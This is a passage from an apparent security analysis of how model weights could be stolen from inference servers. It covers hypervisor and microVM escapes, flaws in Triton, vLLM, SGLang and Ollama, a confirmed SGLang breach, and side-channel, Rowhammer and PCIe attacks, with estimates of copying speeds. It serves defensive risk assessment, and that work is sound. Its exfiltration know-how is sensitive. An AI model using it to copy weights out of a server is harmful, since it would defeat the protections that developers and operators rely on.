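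A virtual machine has its own kernel. If it also has a whole physical GPU, the GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine, and a customer who exploits a driver bug takes over only a machine they already control. Virtual machines therefore protect against the many driver flaws much better than containers do. The benefit is smaller when software divides one GPU among several virtual machines, because part of that software runs on the host. Security NEXT reports that the September 2026 bulletin included a critical flaw in NVIDIA's software for sharing GPUs this way.

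Small virtual machines that start quickly, called microVMs, are now usually recommended for running strangers' code, but they can fail too. In October 2026 the researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw in the code a Linux host uses to handle its virtual machines' network traffic. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* dates the bug to 2008. During a contest run by the cloud company Vercel, Yibelo used it to read about 32 bytes of host memory per packet from Vercel's live service.

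A follow-up attack gained root on the host from inside a Firecracker microVM. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its "jailer", a wrapper that removes most of its privileges. The same attack would have gained much less on a properly configured server. Amazon, which develops Firecracker, said its own cloud services were not affected. Other operators had to install a new kernel on each host and reboot.

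Kata Containers runs each container in a small virtual machine. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера* reports a 2026 flaw that let a root user inside a container create a link on the host and so run code there as root. The flaw affected one version of Kata's runtime, and release 3.31.0 fixed it.

Virtual machines are still considerably safer than containers, because a hypervisor exposes much less code to attack than a full kernel does. But the gap may be narrowing. Yibelo's team used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reasoning, and iTnews reports that the research cost less than $700 in model fees, which leaves out the team's own time and skill. Even so, escapes from virtual machines have been rare partly because so few people could find them, and that rarity is weaker evidence of safety once searching becomes this cheap.

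### Models that fill a whole machine

All of the shared-cloud tests assume that another customer uses the same hardware as the target model, but the most valuable models may not share hardware. A 600 GB model nearly fills the memory of eight 80 GB GPUs, a common number for one server, leaving no room on those GPUs for another customer's model. A developer that runs its own data centre has no outside customers on its machines.

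This is a good objection to the neighbour scenario, but it matters less for small models, which providers place together on the same hardware. Wiz found that AI clouds often ran several customers' programs on the same GPU.

For a large model, the more serious danger is an attacker who enters through the server's own container. They could get in through a bug in the inference engine, a malicious library or an altered container image. They would then have the engine's permissions and could read the weights without escaping the container. An attacker might alter an image by using the kind of access the researchers found in their tests. At Hugging Face, the researchers could overwrite images in the shared registry, and at SAP they found keys with write access to the registries that held SAP's own images. Using a virtual machine or a dedicated host would not stop a server from loading an altered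 image, but checking the image's digital signature could.

An escape can still help this attacker get the weights out. A container's network rules may block connections to the outside, but an attacker with root on the host can often change those rules or switch off the programs that log traffic. The host may also have credentials for the checkpoint store or for other machines in the cluster.

A machine that serves only one model can still run several containers. Operators commonly run monitoring and logging tools beside the engine, each in its own container and with its own bugs. If an attacker takes over one of those tools, its container may be the only barrier between the attacker and the engine's memory. If dedicated machines belong to a shared Kubernetes cluster, an administrator's credential stolen on any machine can also give control of all the others. A developer who wants the full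 benefit of a dedicated host therefore has to separate its cluster administration as well.

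## Flaws found in model-serving software

A bug in the inference engine gives an attacker the shortest route to the weights, because the engine already holds them. If the bug lets an outsider run their own code on the server (remote code execution), the attacker gets the engine's permissions and doesn't need to escape the container.

Most engines consist of several processes, and only some of them hold weights. This separation gives the weights little protection. Code in the process that receives requests may not be able to read the memory of the process that drives the GPU, but both processes normally run under the same account in the same container and can often open the same checkpoint files.

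### NVIDIA Triton

Triton runs models built with many frameworks, each handled by a component called a backend. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in the Python backend, which several other backends use.

In this backend, one part handles requests and a separate process loads and runs the model. They exchange data through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. The region's name was supposed to stay private, but an oversized request could make Triton return an error message containing it. Triton also lets clients name a shared-memory region of their own for inputs and outputs, which avoids sending large amounts of data over the network. It did not check that the region belonged to the client, so a client who supplied the leaked name could read and change the backend's internal data.

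Wiz outlined two ways to use this to take control of the server but withheld the details. An attacker needed a network connection to Triton but no login. Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August.

The exposed region held requests and control data, and weights would not normally pass through it. An attacker who read it would probably not have obtained the model, but one who took control of the process that had loaded the model would have. Wiz lists model theft first among the possible outcomes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* repeats the list. Wiz does not report copying a model, and says only that the chain could "potentially" give an attacker control.

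The error message leaked only a short name, but a few leaked bytes can be enough if they help the attacker take control of the engine. The earlier comparison between the size of a leak and the size of a model doesn't account for this.

### ShadowMQ

The processes of a large engine send each other messages, sometimes between machines. Many engines use a library called ZeroMQ for this. In 2024 Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for building applications on AI models, unpacked incoming ZeroMQ messages with pickle, the format that can run code when a program loads it. The connection required no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run code on the server.

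Meta fixed the flaw in October 2024 by switching to JSON, a format that carries only data. The Hacker News' *Meta's Llama Framework Flaw Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution Risks* (2025) gives the flaw's official severity as 6.3 out of 10, while Snyk rated it 9.3.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other projects and published its findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. In some cases developers had copied the code directly. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a note that it is adapted from vLLM, and the company Modular borrowed from both projects for its Max Server. Oligo and The Hacker News gave the position at the time:

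| Project | Severity | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | 6.3 (Snyk: 9.3) | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | 8.0 | The flaw remained in the old engine, but a newer engine without it had become the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | 8.8 | Fixed in version 0.18.2, which verifies each message with a cryptographic code |
| Modular Max Server | No score | Fixed by replacing pickle |
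| SGLang | No score | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No score | Not fixed |

Oligo recorded its own code running on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It lists theft of model data as a possible consequence but did not demonstrate it.

An attacker first has to reach the ZeroMQ connection. Oligo found thousands of these connections open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to working inference servers. However, its search detected any use of ZeroMQ, which many programs unrelated to AI also use, so the total is a poor guide to how many inference engines were exposed. On a well-configured cluster, only other machines in the cluster can reach these connections, so the flaw would mainly help an intruder who already controls one machine take over the ones that hold the weights.

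### Bleeding Llama

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a memory disclosure flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, with a severity score of 9.1. As with Heartbleed, the software did not check a size supplied by the client. Ollama lets users upload a model file and convert its weights to a different number format. An attacker could upload a file whose stated size was far larger than the data it held. During the conversion, Ollama read past the end of the data and saved whatever came next in its memory as part of the new model. The attacker could then have Ollama upload that model to a server of their choice.

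The attack needed no login. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were open to the internet, and said that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. SentinelLABS reported that it does not. Both can be right, because the default depends on how the user installs Ollama, and the official Docker image listens on all networks.

Cyera's demonstration leaked no weights. Three users chatted with a Llama 3.1 model while the researchers attacked the server, and the leaked memory contained users' prompts, operators' instructions to other models, and environment variables. Cyera's advisory also doesn't list weights among the things an attacker can steal. This is unsurprising because Ollama runs each loaded model in a separate process, and the flaw leaked memory from the main process, which handles users' messages. The flaw might have exposed pieces of a private model that another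 user was converting at the same moment, but Cyera does not report trying this.

Each attempt could collect much more data than a Heartbleed reply contained. The demonstration file was labeled as containing a million two-byte numbers, or about 2 MB. That is plenty of data to search for credentials, and a storage key among them could give an attacker access to the weights.

The upload at the end of the attack may be a bigger danger to a private model than the memory flaw. Cyera found that Ollama would upload a model to any web address that a caller put in the model's name. Cyera uploaded only its own crafted model this way, but the function is meant to send complete models. If a server has no login, a stranger may be able to obtain a stored model without exploiting the memory flaw. The fix for CVE-2026-7482 checks the claimed size against the real one but does not restrict uploads. Cyera recommends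 putting a login in front of every Ollama server, which would protect against both problems.

Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama had a proposed fix by 25 February. Cyera's researcher warned that users would not know the update was urgent unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix. The usual registration process then stalled, and the flaw did not appear in the public register until 1 May. According to The Hacker News, Ollama versions before 0.17.1 are vulnerable.

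### GRIEF

Fuzzing means automatically testing a program with many varied inputs. Most fuzzers look for a single input that breaks the program. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that instead varies how requests overlap, with each request valid on its own. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can choose what to send and when, but has no special access to the server.

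The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, and their May 2026 paper reported 15 flaws. Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, put the total at 16 by July, with 10 confirmed by the engines' developers and four listed in the public register.

Seven of the ten confirmed flaws mixed up data belonging to different requests. Engines save work by reusing parts of their cache when two requests begin with the same text, and a bug in this process can give a request the wrong part of the cache. In one test, a model gave the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, 87, in all ten trials when the request ran alone. When the request overlapped with another that triggered the bug, the model answered 63 every time, in fluent prose and with no error message.

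It is unclear how much private text these bugs can reveal. Brachfeld writes that in some cases one user's prompt appeared in another's session. Zhao and colleagues describe a wrong value copied from another request, but three unrelated attack texts all produced exactly the same corrupted output. That suggests the attack disturbed the victim's calculation without passing on the attacker's words. They say the effect they evaluated is not "arbitrary targeted exfiltration".

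Other flaws affected availability. A single client, with no more than one request running at a time, nearly stopped a vLLM server for everyone else. Only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token in 47 minutes. After about two minutes of searching, GRIEF also found a combination of requests that crashed SGLang.

These bugs don't give a customer the weights. The cache and the weights are both in GPU memory, but the bugs make the engine use the wrong part of the cache, and the customer still receives only generated text. The paper withholds the exact triggers and does not list fixed versions. It is only indirectly relevant to weight theft, in that a few hours of testing found serious mistakes in two of the most widely used engines, so these engines probably contain others.

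### Other serious flaws in 2026

Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* describes a vLLM flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. A malformed image made vLLM reveal memory addresses, which operating systems randomise so that attackers cannot predict them. An attacker who had these addresses could exploit a separate bug in the code that decodes JPEG 2000 images and take over the server. As with Triton, the leak was small but made the rest of the attack practical. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. Servers that accept only text should be safe from this attack, since it starts with an image.

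In June 2026 vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw in how the engine loads models. NVD's *CVE 2026 41523* (2026) explains that an attacker could publish a malicious model on Hugging Face that would run code on a vLLM server that loaded it. vLLM's check against this was an "assert" statement, which Python skips in its optimised mode, so the attack worked only on servers running in that mode. Version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw. A developer that serves only its own models would not have been exposed unless an attacker could tamper with them.

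The most serious recent SGLang flaw in the public register is in a debugging tool. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), the tool accepts a filter, a short expression that selects what to record. An attacker could write a filter that escaped its restrictions and ran code in the scheduler process. That process also runs the model, so the attacker's code would be in the same process as the weights. The flaw has a severity score of 9.2 and can be exploited without a login, but only if an operator has turned on the tool's network interface. The entry, published on 16 October, covers versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 and lists no fixed version.

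A flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw, software for running AI agents more safely, put model servers on developers' own computers at risk. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026) reports that one visit to a malicious website could give an attacker full control of the server. The server was Ollama, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, and the attacker could then plant hidden instructions in the model. NSFOCUS knew of no real attacks when the flaw became public in August.

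### Confirmed attacks

The clearest confirmed attack on an inference engine took place on 8 November 2026. NEAR AI (2026), a company that offers private access to AI models, reported that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code remotely on one of its inference servers. The intruder then moved into other systems, downloaded the account details of about 100 users, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents. Logs exposed two customers' API keys.

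The SGLang server ran under confidential computing, which is meant to keep even NEAR AI from reading customers' requests. The intruder's code ran inside the protected area, so the intruder could have read those requests as the server processed them.

NEAR AI's report does not mention weights. Code running on that server could probably have reached them, but NEAR AI describes the models in its protected environment as open, so most would not have been worth stealing. The case shows that an outsider can use an engine bug to run code beside the weights, but not whether the intruder could have copied a large model out unnoticed.

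NEAR AI fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported it to the SGLang project. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company has not given the flaw's register number or the versions affected. It is therefore unclear whether the intruder used the debugging flaw from October or one that SGLang's developers did not know about. If the developers did not know about it, other SGLang operators could not have installed a fix beforehand.

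Attackers have also used flaws in software that sits in front of models. In June 2026 CISA confirmed attacks on the LiteLLM gateway through a flaw that let a user with any valid key run commands on the gateway's server. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers could do this without a key by combining the flaw with a second one, although nobody had confirmed that attackers did. The gateway holds API keys but doesn't need to hold weights.

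### Disclosed flaws and exploited flaws

The number of known flaws is growing quickly. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the public register had added more than 100,000 of them during the year by mid-November. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looked specifically at AI software. Google counted 212 flaws disclosed between January and August in software that runs or serves models, including vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

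Nearly a quarter of the 212 involved either interfaces that required no login or server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on their behalf. Google says such flaws can let attackers extract checkpoints, among other things. A forged request comes from a trusted machine, so it may reach storage that the attacker cannot reach directly.

Attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers disclose. VulnCheck puts the share at 1.4 per cent, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). Google's figure is only 0.23 per cent, or about one in 431, but it covers flaws disclosed in 2026, which attackers had at most eight months to use. If attackers treated serving software like any other software, these rates would give

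212 × 0.014 ≈ 3 exploited flaws, or 212 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.5.

The public evidence is consistent with numbers this small. Google found only a handful of exploited flaws in all AI software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* lists the kinds of AI product that VulnCheck knew attackers had exploited by mid-2026. These include gateways, agents and workload-scaling platforms, but not inference engines. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that at the end of September Google had not seen any attack on AI infrastructure that used an undisclosed flaw. The attack on NEAR AI came less than six weeks later.

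Even if the share is low, a given server may be unsafe, because an attacker needs only one working flaw. The share can also fall while attacks increase. VulnCheck found that the number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent, largely because developers now use AI to find bugs in their own software, while the number of exploited flaws grew by 10 per cent. These figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, which could easily include a spy's single use of an engine flaw.

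AI may especially increase the number of serious flaws found in inference engines. Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI allow remote code execution, compared with 26 per cent of the others. It attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing AI tools at important infrastructure, which now includes inference engines. Finding these flaws helps defenders as long as operators install the fixes quickly. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

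### What "model theft" means in an advisory

Wiz and Oligo list model theft as a consequence, which they infer from an attacker's ability to run code. The inference is reasonable, but none of the research described here shows anyone copying a complete model from a server. A thief would still have to find the weights, put them in a usable order and send many gigabytes out of the network without being stopped.

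The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that theft is difficult. Researchers usually test engines with public models, and copying one of those would add little to a demonstration of code execution. Vendors also fix code execution flaws whether or not the finder has copied a model, so researchers have little reason to do the extra work.

All of these findings concern software that outsiders can download and study. The leading laboratories may serve their most valuable models with private engines, and there is no public research showing whether those engines have more or fewer bugs. They might have fewer because their developers review them more carefully, or more because fewer people look for them. They could also contain flaws from copied code, which is how ShadowMQ spread between companies.

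Public and private engines aren't completely separate, however. Oligo cites SGLang's list of adopters, which includes the AI developer xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The list doesn't show which models these companies run on SGLang or how much they have changed the code, but any company that uses an unmodified version inherits its published flaws.

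## Side channels and direct memory reads in the laboratory

Even a bug-free inference engine can leak data, because the hardware it runs on has its own weaknesses. In laboratory attacks, researchers have exploited these weaknesses to recover model designs, users' text, cryptographic keys and, in a few cases, weights. The attacks that need little access are usually far too slow to copy a model, and most of the fast ones need physical access or control of the host.

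### A model's architecture

An attacker who can watch a computer's internal traffic can learn a model's architecture without reading any of its data. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) assumes an attacker with probes on a small device that runs a model outside a data centre. On the PCIe link, the attacker sees when each GPU step starts and ends, and how much data the CPU copies to the GPU. On the memory bus, they see the time and address of every read and write. From this they can work out how much data each step uses and how soon later steps reuse it. Different kinds of layer leave different patterns, so the attacker can infer the sequence of layers, but not the value of any weight.

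An attacker can learn something similar, though much less detailed, with software alone. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one data-centre GPU into several instances, each with its own processors and memory, so that a cloud company can rent them to different customers. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found that the instances still share one component, the last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which caches recently used memory addresses. A program in one instance can detect when other instances use this cache by measuring delays in its own memory accesses.

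On an A30 GPU, the pattern during the first 30 seconds of a training run identified with 100 per cent accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks the neighbour was using. Zhang and colleagues call this result preliminary. A framework's name is of little use to a thief, and even a thief who knew the complete architecture would still have to train the model. The architecture becomes useful to someone who also has a raw copy of the weights and needs to put them in order.

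### Users' text

GPU programs keep the data they are working on in local memory, a small, fast store inside the chip. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf, describes GPUs that did not clear this memory between programs. An attacker with ordinary user access to the victim's GPU could run a program that read local memory without first writing to it, and so collect whatever the previous program had left there.

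The researchers first tested this with a "writer" program that filled local memory with known values and a "listener" that looked for them. They then used a listener to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD but not NVIDIA, although earlier academic work had found NVIDIA GPUs leaking memory between programs in similar ways, even across virtual machines.

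Pieces of the weights can also pass through local memory when a program uses it for matrix multiplication, but a thief would get them as scattered fragments mixed with other data. The complete copy of the model sits in the GPU's main memory, which this flaw did not expose.

### Keys: leaks between virtual machines

A processor often has to wait for a value from memory before it knows which instructions come next. To save time, it guesses and works ahead. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the data it touched remains in its cache, where an attacker can detect traces of it by timing memory accesses. In January 2018 researchers disclosed two attacks based on this behaviour. Meltdown let a program read the operating system's memory. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) tricked a victim program into working ahead on its own secrets, and warned that a sound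 solution would require new processor designs. Vendors have since changed some designs but also relied on many separate software fixes, and two attacks published in 2025 got around them.

VMScape, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, targets QEMU, a program on the host that gives virtual machines their disks and other devices. A customer with an ordinary virtual machine can read QEMU's memory by influencing the processor's guesses about which code will run next while QEMU is running. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, gives a rate of 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor.

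According to a passage quoted in SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the researchers found and read a disk-encryption key in 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. SC Media gives 128 seconds, which may leave out the search for the key, since it is enough time to read 4,096 bytes at 32 bytes a second. SC Media also reports that the leaked data was 98.7 per cent accurate and that 43 per cent of attempts succeeded.

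Clouds normally run a separate QEMU process for each virtual machine, so reading one of these processes is not the same as reading another customer's machine. The attack works on every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5, and *VMSCAPE*, in the Linux kernel documentation, also lists several Intel generations, including recent ones. Linux distributions have released a fix that clears the processor's record of past guesses before QEMU runs again.

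In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues read another virtual machine's memory on Google's cloud. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two weaknesses that the industry thought it had under control. The first is a processor flaw from January 2018 that lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the fastest cache of its processor core. Clouds responded by emptying this cache at certain moments and by not letting two customers use a core at the same time, but the hypervisor still uses the core alongside the customer. The second weakness is a common type of code in the hypervisor, which the researchers used to load data of their choice into the cache and then read it from there.

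Hertogh and colleagues rented machines through ordinary customer accounts, with permission from Google and Amazon, and attacked only their own virtual machines. On Google's cloud, they obtained a web server's complete private key in 25 of 28 runs, after 14.2 hours on average. The first step, locating a reference point in the host's memory, took nearly 11 of those hours, and reading the key itself took about 25 minutes. The leak ran at roughly one byte a second, and about half the bytes were wrong at that speed, so the attack software had to keep checking its progress. It verified the finished key by testing for prime numbers, as entrants in the Heartbleed challenge had done. Heavy traffic from other virtual machines made no real difference, and all ten runs with such traffic succeeded.

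On Amazon's cloud, the same attack exposed only non-sensitive data about the host, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000 and added a broader protection of its own. Both companies also patched the code that the attack exploited. Neither company's monitoring had detected the tests, which lasted several months.

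Both attacks threaten credentials. Hertogh and colleagues could read any byte of the victim's memory, so a storage credential in a model server's main memory would have been as reachable as the web server's key. A thief can check a credential by trying to log in, since it has no primes to test. However, L1TF Reloaded needs an Intel processor from the Coffee Lake generation or earlier, and servers with recent GPUs usually have newer ones. VMScape affects current processors, but only on hosts that run strangers' virtual machines.

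Weights are a different matter. At the speed of VMScape, one terabyte would take

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 32 bytes per second ≈ 31 billion seconds ≈ 990 years,

while a 32-byte key takes one second once the attacker has found it. The 30 GB model from the earlier examples would take about 30 years. A thief could speed this up by attacking many servers that hold the same model, and with a thousand leaks running at once, the terabyte would take about a year. But these attacks read data that passes through the processor's caches, and the contents of GPU memory normally do not, so after start-up there may be no weights left for them to collect.

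### GPU Rowhammer

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row repeatedly and quickly, it can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers discovered this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds rent out. The researchers used the flipped bits to make a model less accurate, but this did not reveal its weights.

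GPUBreach, a second attack from the same team at the University of Toronto, flips bits in a GPU's page tables, which determine what part of the GPU's memory each program can use. This lets an unprivileged program read and change any of the GPU's memory, according to Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026). The program can then exploit bugs in NVIDIA's driver to become root on the host.

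According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, GPUBreach works even when the input-output memory management unit, which restricts DMA, is on. The attack bypasses this restriction by corrupting data that the driver trusts, in memory that the GPU is allowed to use.

Fast attacks usually need physical or privileged access, but GPUBreach only requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the model. Once the program has corrupted the GPU's page tables, it reads memory with ordinary GPU instructions, so it should be able to copy weights quickly. Smaller models are more likely targets because they share GPUs more often.

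To defend against Rowhammer, NVIDIA mainly recommends turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the memory can repair errors. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains that ECC corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but is unreliable when more bits flip together. Consumer GPUs without ECC have no protection against GPUBreach.

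In September 2026, *GPUThor* reported an attack that causes up to 23,500 times as many bit flips on GPUs as earlier attacks, and concluded that ECC is not a secure defence. ECC had looked adequate while attackers could produce only a few flips.

These attacks all target GDDR memory, which is used in workstation and gaming cards and some data-centre cards. *GPUThor* also mentions only GDDR in its account of earlier GPU attacks. The H100 and the other large GPUs that run the most valuable models use HBM, so none of these results demonstrates an attack on them. This is only slightly reassuring, because HBM stores bits as charges in the same basic way, and GPU Rowhammer attacks went from the first bit flips to breaking ECC in little more than a year.

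### Weights from physical measurements

*BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered individual weights from the electromagnetic signals that a GPU gives off as it calculates. The researchers measured signals from the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, two small NVIDIA boards for devices such as robots and cameras. Each board ran a variant of EfficientNet, an image classifier.

The signal varies slightly with the numbers the chip is processing. If attackers know the input, they can guess a weight, predict how the signal would vary if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with many measurements. A GPU adds up each result in stages, so attackers who have found the first few weights can calculate the running total and use it to find the next ones. The researchers first had to study the compiled code to learn which weights went into which stage.

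After the researchers had collected and aligned the measurements, each weight took six minutes to extract in 16-bit format or five minutes in 8-bit format. The basic version of EfficientNet has about 5.3 million weights, which would take 60 years at six minutes each. A model with 30 billion 8-bit weights would take about 285,000 years. More computers could probably share the analysis, but no plausible number would make it practical for a large model. A data-centre GPU would also be harder to measure, because it does far more calculations at once and each one adds noise to the signal. *BarraCUDA* proves that a GPU's emissions contain information about the weights, but the attack mainly threatens small models in devices that an attacker can take home.

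Recording the PCIe link is much more efficient, because the weights cross it as plain data. *Hermes Attack* (2020), by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can connect a device that records this traffic, such as a protocol analyser, which engineers use to find hardware faults. Each packet carries an address and up to 512 bytes of data. From these packets, the researchers rebuilt complete models that were as accurate as the originals.

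The models were image classifiers, including versions of VGG and ResNet, all with far fewer than a billion weights, and the GPUs were consumer cards. A 30 GB model would fill at least 59 million packets, but the attacker would be copying the weights instead of inferring them one at a time, so the main limit on model size would be how much the instrument can record.

Timing is a bigger obstacle because the weights normally cross the link only at start-up, so an attacker who connects a recorder to a running server has to wait for a restart or cause one. In tests by Jain and colleagues, traffic during loading peaked at about 6 GB per second, so a 30 GB model could pass in about five seconds. Confidential computing can encrypt this traffic.

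Jain and colleagues also repeated the attack on a small image classifier and again recovered it without loss. They had no recording hardware, so they logged the transfers in software and generated the packets a recorder would have captured. Their experiment therefore tested the reconstruction method but not how hard it is to tap a modern server.

### Bulk copies of GPU memory

Jain and colleagues cite *TunneLs for Bootlegging* as proof that a machine outside the service can copy all of a GPU's memory by using idle capacity on the PCIe link. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* describes no such attack and does not discuss idle PCIe capacity. It does describe two other methods of moving data, which need very different kinds of access.

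The paper's attack is a covert channel, a hidden way for two cooperating programs to exchange data when the system is supposed to keep them apart. The attacker rents one MIG instance of a GPU and must also have a program inside the victim's instance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of malicious code hidden in a machine-learning framework to steal trained models. Neither program needs special privileges. The planted program sends a 0 or a 1 by crowding one of two parts of the shared address cache. The attacker's program detects the crowding because some of its own memory accesses then take more than 1,250 clock cycles instead of fewer than 850.

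On an A100 at a commercial provider, Puzl Cloud, the channel carried 31 kilobits a second with about 99.8 per cent accuracy. The rate was 25 kilobits a second while the victim's instance was training a model. The researchers used their own accounts for both sides. They reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 but had no news of a fix when they published.

The covert channel lets a planted program that already has access to the weights send them out when the attacker cannot use the network. The test data was only 8 kilobytes. At full speed, sending 30 GB would take 88 days, or about five months at the fastest speed that produced no errors in the laboratory. An attacker might find that worthwhile for a small model on a server that nobody restarts, but sending a credential would take only a fraction of a second.

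Researchers have since questioned other parts of MIG's isolation. Zhang and colleagues did not test the GPU's data cache, because NVIDIA had shown that MIG divides it between instances. *PAGE404* (2026) describes breaking GPU isolation through page migration, and its reference list includes a 2026 paper on a side-channel attack against MIG's division of the cache.

The other method in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* does copy GPU memory in bulk, but it is a research tool. Zhang and colleagues needed to find the GPU's page tables, so they added a function to the host's NVIDIA driver. The function uses the GPU's copy engines, which move data by DMA, to send any range of GPU memory to the host, where it is saved to a file. An attacker would have to install the altered driver on the model server, which takes root access or similar control over the host. Someone with that much control can also reach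 the weights in other ways, such as with NVIDIA's own checkpoint function. The altered driver's advantage is that it may not have to stop the inference engine first.

Jain and colleagues describe this access inconsistently. In one place the attacker is another host with "driver-level access", and in another, someone with physical access to the GPU. They also assume that the server's own drivers are trustworthy, although the original tool is an altered version of such a driver. Neither paper demonstrates a copy made from a separate machine, so the bulk read should count as an attack by someone who already controls the host.

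Jain and colleagues used the technique from *TunneLs for Bootlegging* to dump memory on a server with L40S GPUs. Copying 48 GB took about 45 seconds, or roughly 1 GB per second. They then tried to rebuild models from the dumps, assuming that the thief knew the architecture and had one example input with its correct output. They grouped neighbouring blocks of memory into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the model gave the right output.

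The method could rebuild models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours. The largest had 16 Llama layers, half as many as the full 8-billion-weight Llama model. Trying different orders becomes much slower as the number of segments grows, so the method might not work for a model of several hundred gigabytes.

Zhang and colleagues found that a dump of GPU memory also contains the page tables of every running program, which record how each program's scattered blocks of memory fit together. A thief with a complete dump could use these tables to put the blocks back in order, and would then only have to work out which part of the model each block belonged to.

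### Speed and access

The table compares the attacks for which a speed is available. The last column assumes that the attacker can reach the weights and that the speed stays the same, which makes the slower methods look better than they are.

| Attack | Hardware | Attacker's position | What the researchers recovered | Speed | Time for 30 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Two NVIDIA Jetson boards | Physical access, with known inputs | Individual weights | One weight in 5 to 6 minutes | 285,000 years |
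| L1TF Reloaded | Older Intel processors on Google's cloud | Customer on the same host | A web server's private key | About 1 byte per second | 950 years |
| VMScape | AMD Zen 4 processor | Customer on the host | A disk-encryption key | 32 bytes per second | 30 years |
| TunneLs covert channel | NVIDIA A30 and A100 | Customer on the same GPU, with a program planted in the victim's instance | Test data | 31 kilobits per second | 88 days |
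| GPU memory dump | NVIDIA L40S | Control of the host's GPU driver | Models of up to 11 GB | About 1 GB per second | 28 seconds |
| PCIe recording | Consumer GPUs | Physical access while the model loads | Complete image classifiers | As fast as the server loads the model | About 5 seconds at 6 GB per second |

Side channels get faster over time. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that covert channels on GPUs have improved greatly and now match early ones on ordinary processors. But VMScape would have to become about 12,000 times as fast to copy a terabyte in a month, and an attacker would still have to find the weights in memory that it can read. Until then, the main danger from slow leaks is that they could expose a credential for the checkpoint store.

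The fast methods are practical for administrators, technicians and intruders who have already taken over the host. GPUBreach would put an ordinary customer in nearly the same position, though so far only on GPUs with GDDR memory.

Most of the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the largest was the 11 GB reconstruction. The survey found in 2024 that the security of large language models spread over several GPUs was still mostly unexplored. Model size may matter less for a bulk copy, though, because every GPU in the server can send out its own part. A 600 GB model split evenly across eight GPUs puts 75 GB on each. At the speed that Jain and colleagues measured, an intruder who controlled the driver could copy the whole model in little more than a minute, if the host had room for it.

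## Hardware isolation and scrambled memory layouts: tests of the defences

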